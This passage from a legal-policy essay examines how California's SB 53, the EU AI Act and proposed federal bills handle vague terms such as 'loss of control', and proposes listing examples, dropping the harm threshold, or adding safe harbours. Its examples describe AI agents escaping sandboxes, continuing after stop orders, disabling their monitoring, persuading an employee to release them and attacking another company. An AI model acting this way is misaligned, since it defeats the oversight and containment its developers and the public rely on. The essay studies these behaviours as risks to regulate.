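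Developers who argued that "loss of control" is meaningless would face the same reply Judge Bernal gave about "dataset", because several of them use the phrase in their own frameworks. But the reply would be weaker for "loss of control", since the companies that use the phrase test for quite different things, whereas people in the industry mostly agree on what a dataset is.

### Who has the last word

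Courts can also reject an agency's interpretation. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means. They may still draw on an agency's experience, and they must respect a choice that Congress has clearly given to the agency.

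*Loper Bright* does not apply to SB 53, because California's courts have their own approach to state law. They weigh an agency's interpretation according to the agency's expertise and how carefully and consistently it reached its view. But *Loper Bright* matters for the bills in Congress. If Congress passed the Frontier Act without defining "loss of control", an agency could publish a sensible definition and a judge could replace it with another. Different courts might disagree for years. Congress can avoid much of this by expressly authorising an agency to define the term, as New York's legislature did when it let an office adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act. Lawmakers who want a term to adapt therefore have to write that power into the law rather than rely on vague wording.

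In the EU, the principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and predictable, especially when they can lead to penalties, but EU courts tolerate a fair amount of vagueness in rules that apply to professional businesses. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for price-fixing companies and hid the evidence. EU law bans anticompetitive agreements between companies, but AC-Treuhand did not sell the products or compete in that market. The EU's highest court still upheld its fines in 2015. It held that the firm should have expected the ban to cover its conduct, if necessary after taking legal advice, even though no court had yet ruled on a similar consultancy.

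On that reasoning, OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly claim surprise if a court decided that "serious incident" covers an attack on another company's servers. They could more plausibly claim surprise at a ruling about models they had not released, because even a good lawyer cannot predict much from the Commission's statement that internal use might count as placing a model on the market.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

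Schuett and colleagues' proposal to begin with principles and move towards rules depends on seven assumptions they stated in 2024. Events since then have supported most of them.

| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Supported. Few people had planned for hundreds of agents attacking another company together |
| Many safety practices are new | Mostly supported, though monitoring a network for unexpected traffic is an old practice |
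| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Probably still true of testing models, but outsiders discovered several escapes before the developers did |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Supported, although OpenAI also filed a report that it may not have owed |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Supported. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press |
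| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested, because no regulator is publicly known to have rejected a developer's threshold |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Mostly supported. They have the money and the lawyers |

The recommendation also sets conditions for governments, and their record in meeting them is worse. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have investigative powers and enough discretion to correct bad practices. They suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and even that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The EU has the investigative powers. California has loose duties without most of this oversight, so its approach is closer to the FSA's treatment of Northern Rock than to what Schuett and colleagues proposed.

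Governments have also been slow to hire. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In California, *SB 53* estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year. It estimated that enforcement staff at the Department of Justice would cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars "at a minimum", which would pay for one or two lawyers.

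Legislators also made the wrong duties vague. Schuett and colleagues think that rules on how to test models should stay broad principles for now, because the science is young and developers know their own models best. But they think reporting duties can already be "quite specific", because officials know roughly what information they want and companies have an interest in withholding it. SB 53 and the AI Act are specific about reporting deadlines but vague about the events that start them. "Loss of control" may be a reasonable term for a risk that a developer must study, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether the developer must send a report within 15 days.

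They would prefer more rules from the start if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the companies could develop new ones equally well, or if legal certainty were a major aim. At least the first condition may soon be met for containing agents. Regulators could require developers to log every outside connection an agent makes, without waiting for agreement on what "control" means.

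### Three repairs

Lawmakers could improve the reporting duties without perfectly defining "loss of control". They could add a list of examples, remove the harm threshold, or offer a safe harbour, which would protect companies from some penalties if they meet certain conditions.

A law could keep the general term and list examples of what it covers, such as an agent that connects to a machine outside its permitted addresses, continues after an order to stop, or disables its monitoring. The sandbox case would then clearly be a loss of control. Judge Bernal's ruling suggests that such a list can give fair warning even if it is incomplete. In the EU, the AI Office could publish examples for the Code's terms as guidance, but in California the legislature would have to act.

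A list of examples may lead companies to treat anything missing from it as permitted. Lawyers can also use the examples to narrow the general term, because courts often assume that unlisted cases must resemble the listed ones. All three examples above involve computer systems, so a company could argue that an agent that talks an employee into releasing it does not count. Somebody must therefore keep updating the list, and under *Fox* a new example may not apply to earlier events. In California, a list would change very little unless legislators removed the injury condition.

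Removing the words "causing death or bodily injury" would leave the trigger without a harm threshold and bring most harmless escapes within the duty. The work for officials looks manageable, since the 1,500 reports a year in the earlier estimate would occupy three or four people if each report took half a day.

Another drawback is that a file of recent escapes would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, since it would describe weaknesses that developers may not have fixed. Industry groups raised a similar objection to SB 53's confidential risk summaries. A company that must report every escape it finds also has a reason to look less carefully. Legislators could address this by also requiring companies to monitor their agents, as OpenAI has proposed for California. Because only the vague term would then exclude trivial escapes, this change works much better together with a list.

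A legislature could create a safe harbour that protects companies from penalties for what they report. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can describe the event to a programme run by NASA, usually within ten days, and the aviation regulator will then normally not penalise the pilot. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI would make companies less afraid to report doubtful cases, which matters most when nobody is sure what the term covers. But a careless company could avoid a penalty for poor containment by reporting each escape. Legislators could instead follow the Code, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing but does not excuse the conduct either.

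Industry groups asked California for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. That grace period would make more sense for a missing document than for a report that officials need within days.

A safe harbour can also protect companies that meet a specified safety standard, as SB 813 would. The firm in the earlier example, which must spend between $5 million and $15 million on safety, spent too little when the expected penalty was $8 million and too much when it was $12 million. Suppose the law protects any firm that spends $10 million. The firm then spends $10 million in both cases, because raising its spending from $5 million to $10 million costs less than either the penalty or the uncertainty.

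The danger is choosing the wrong figure. If the law protected firms that spent $7 million, the firm would spend $7 million in both cases. A firm that had been spending $15 million out of caution would cut its safety budget by more than half, and people injured as a result might lose their right to compensation. A legislature that does not yet know which precautions work would do better to protect honest reports than compliance with a standard.
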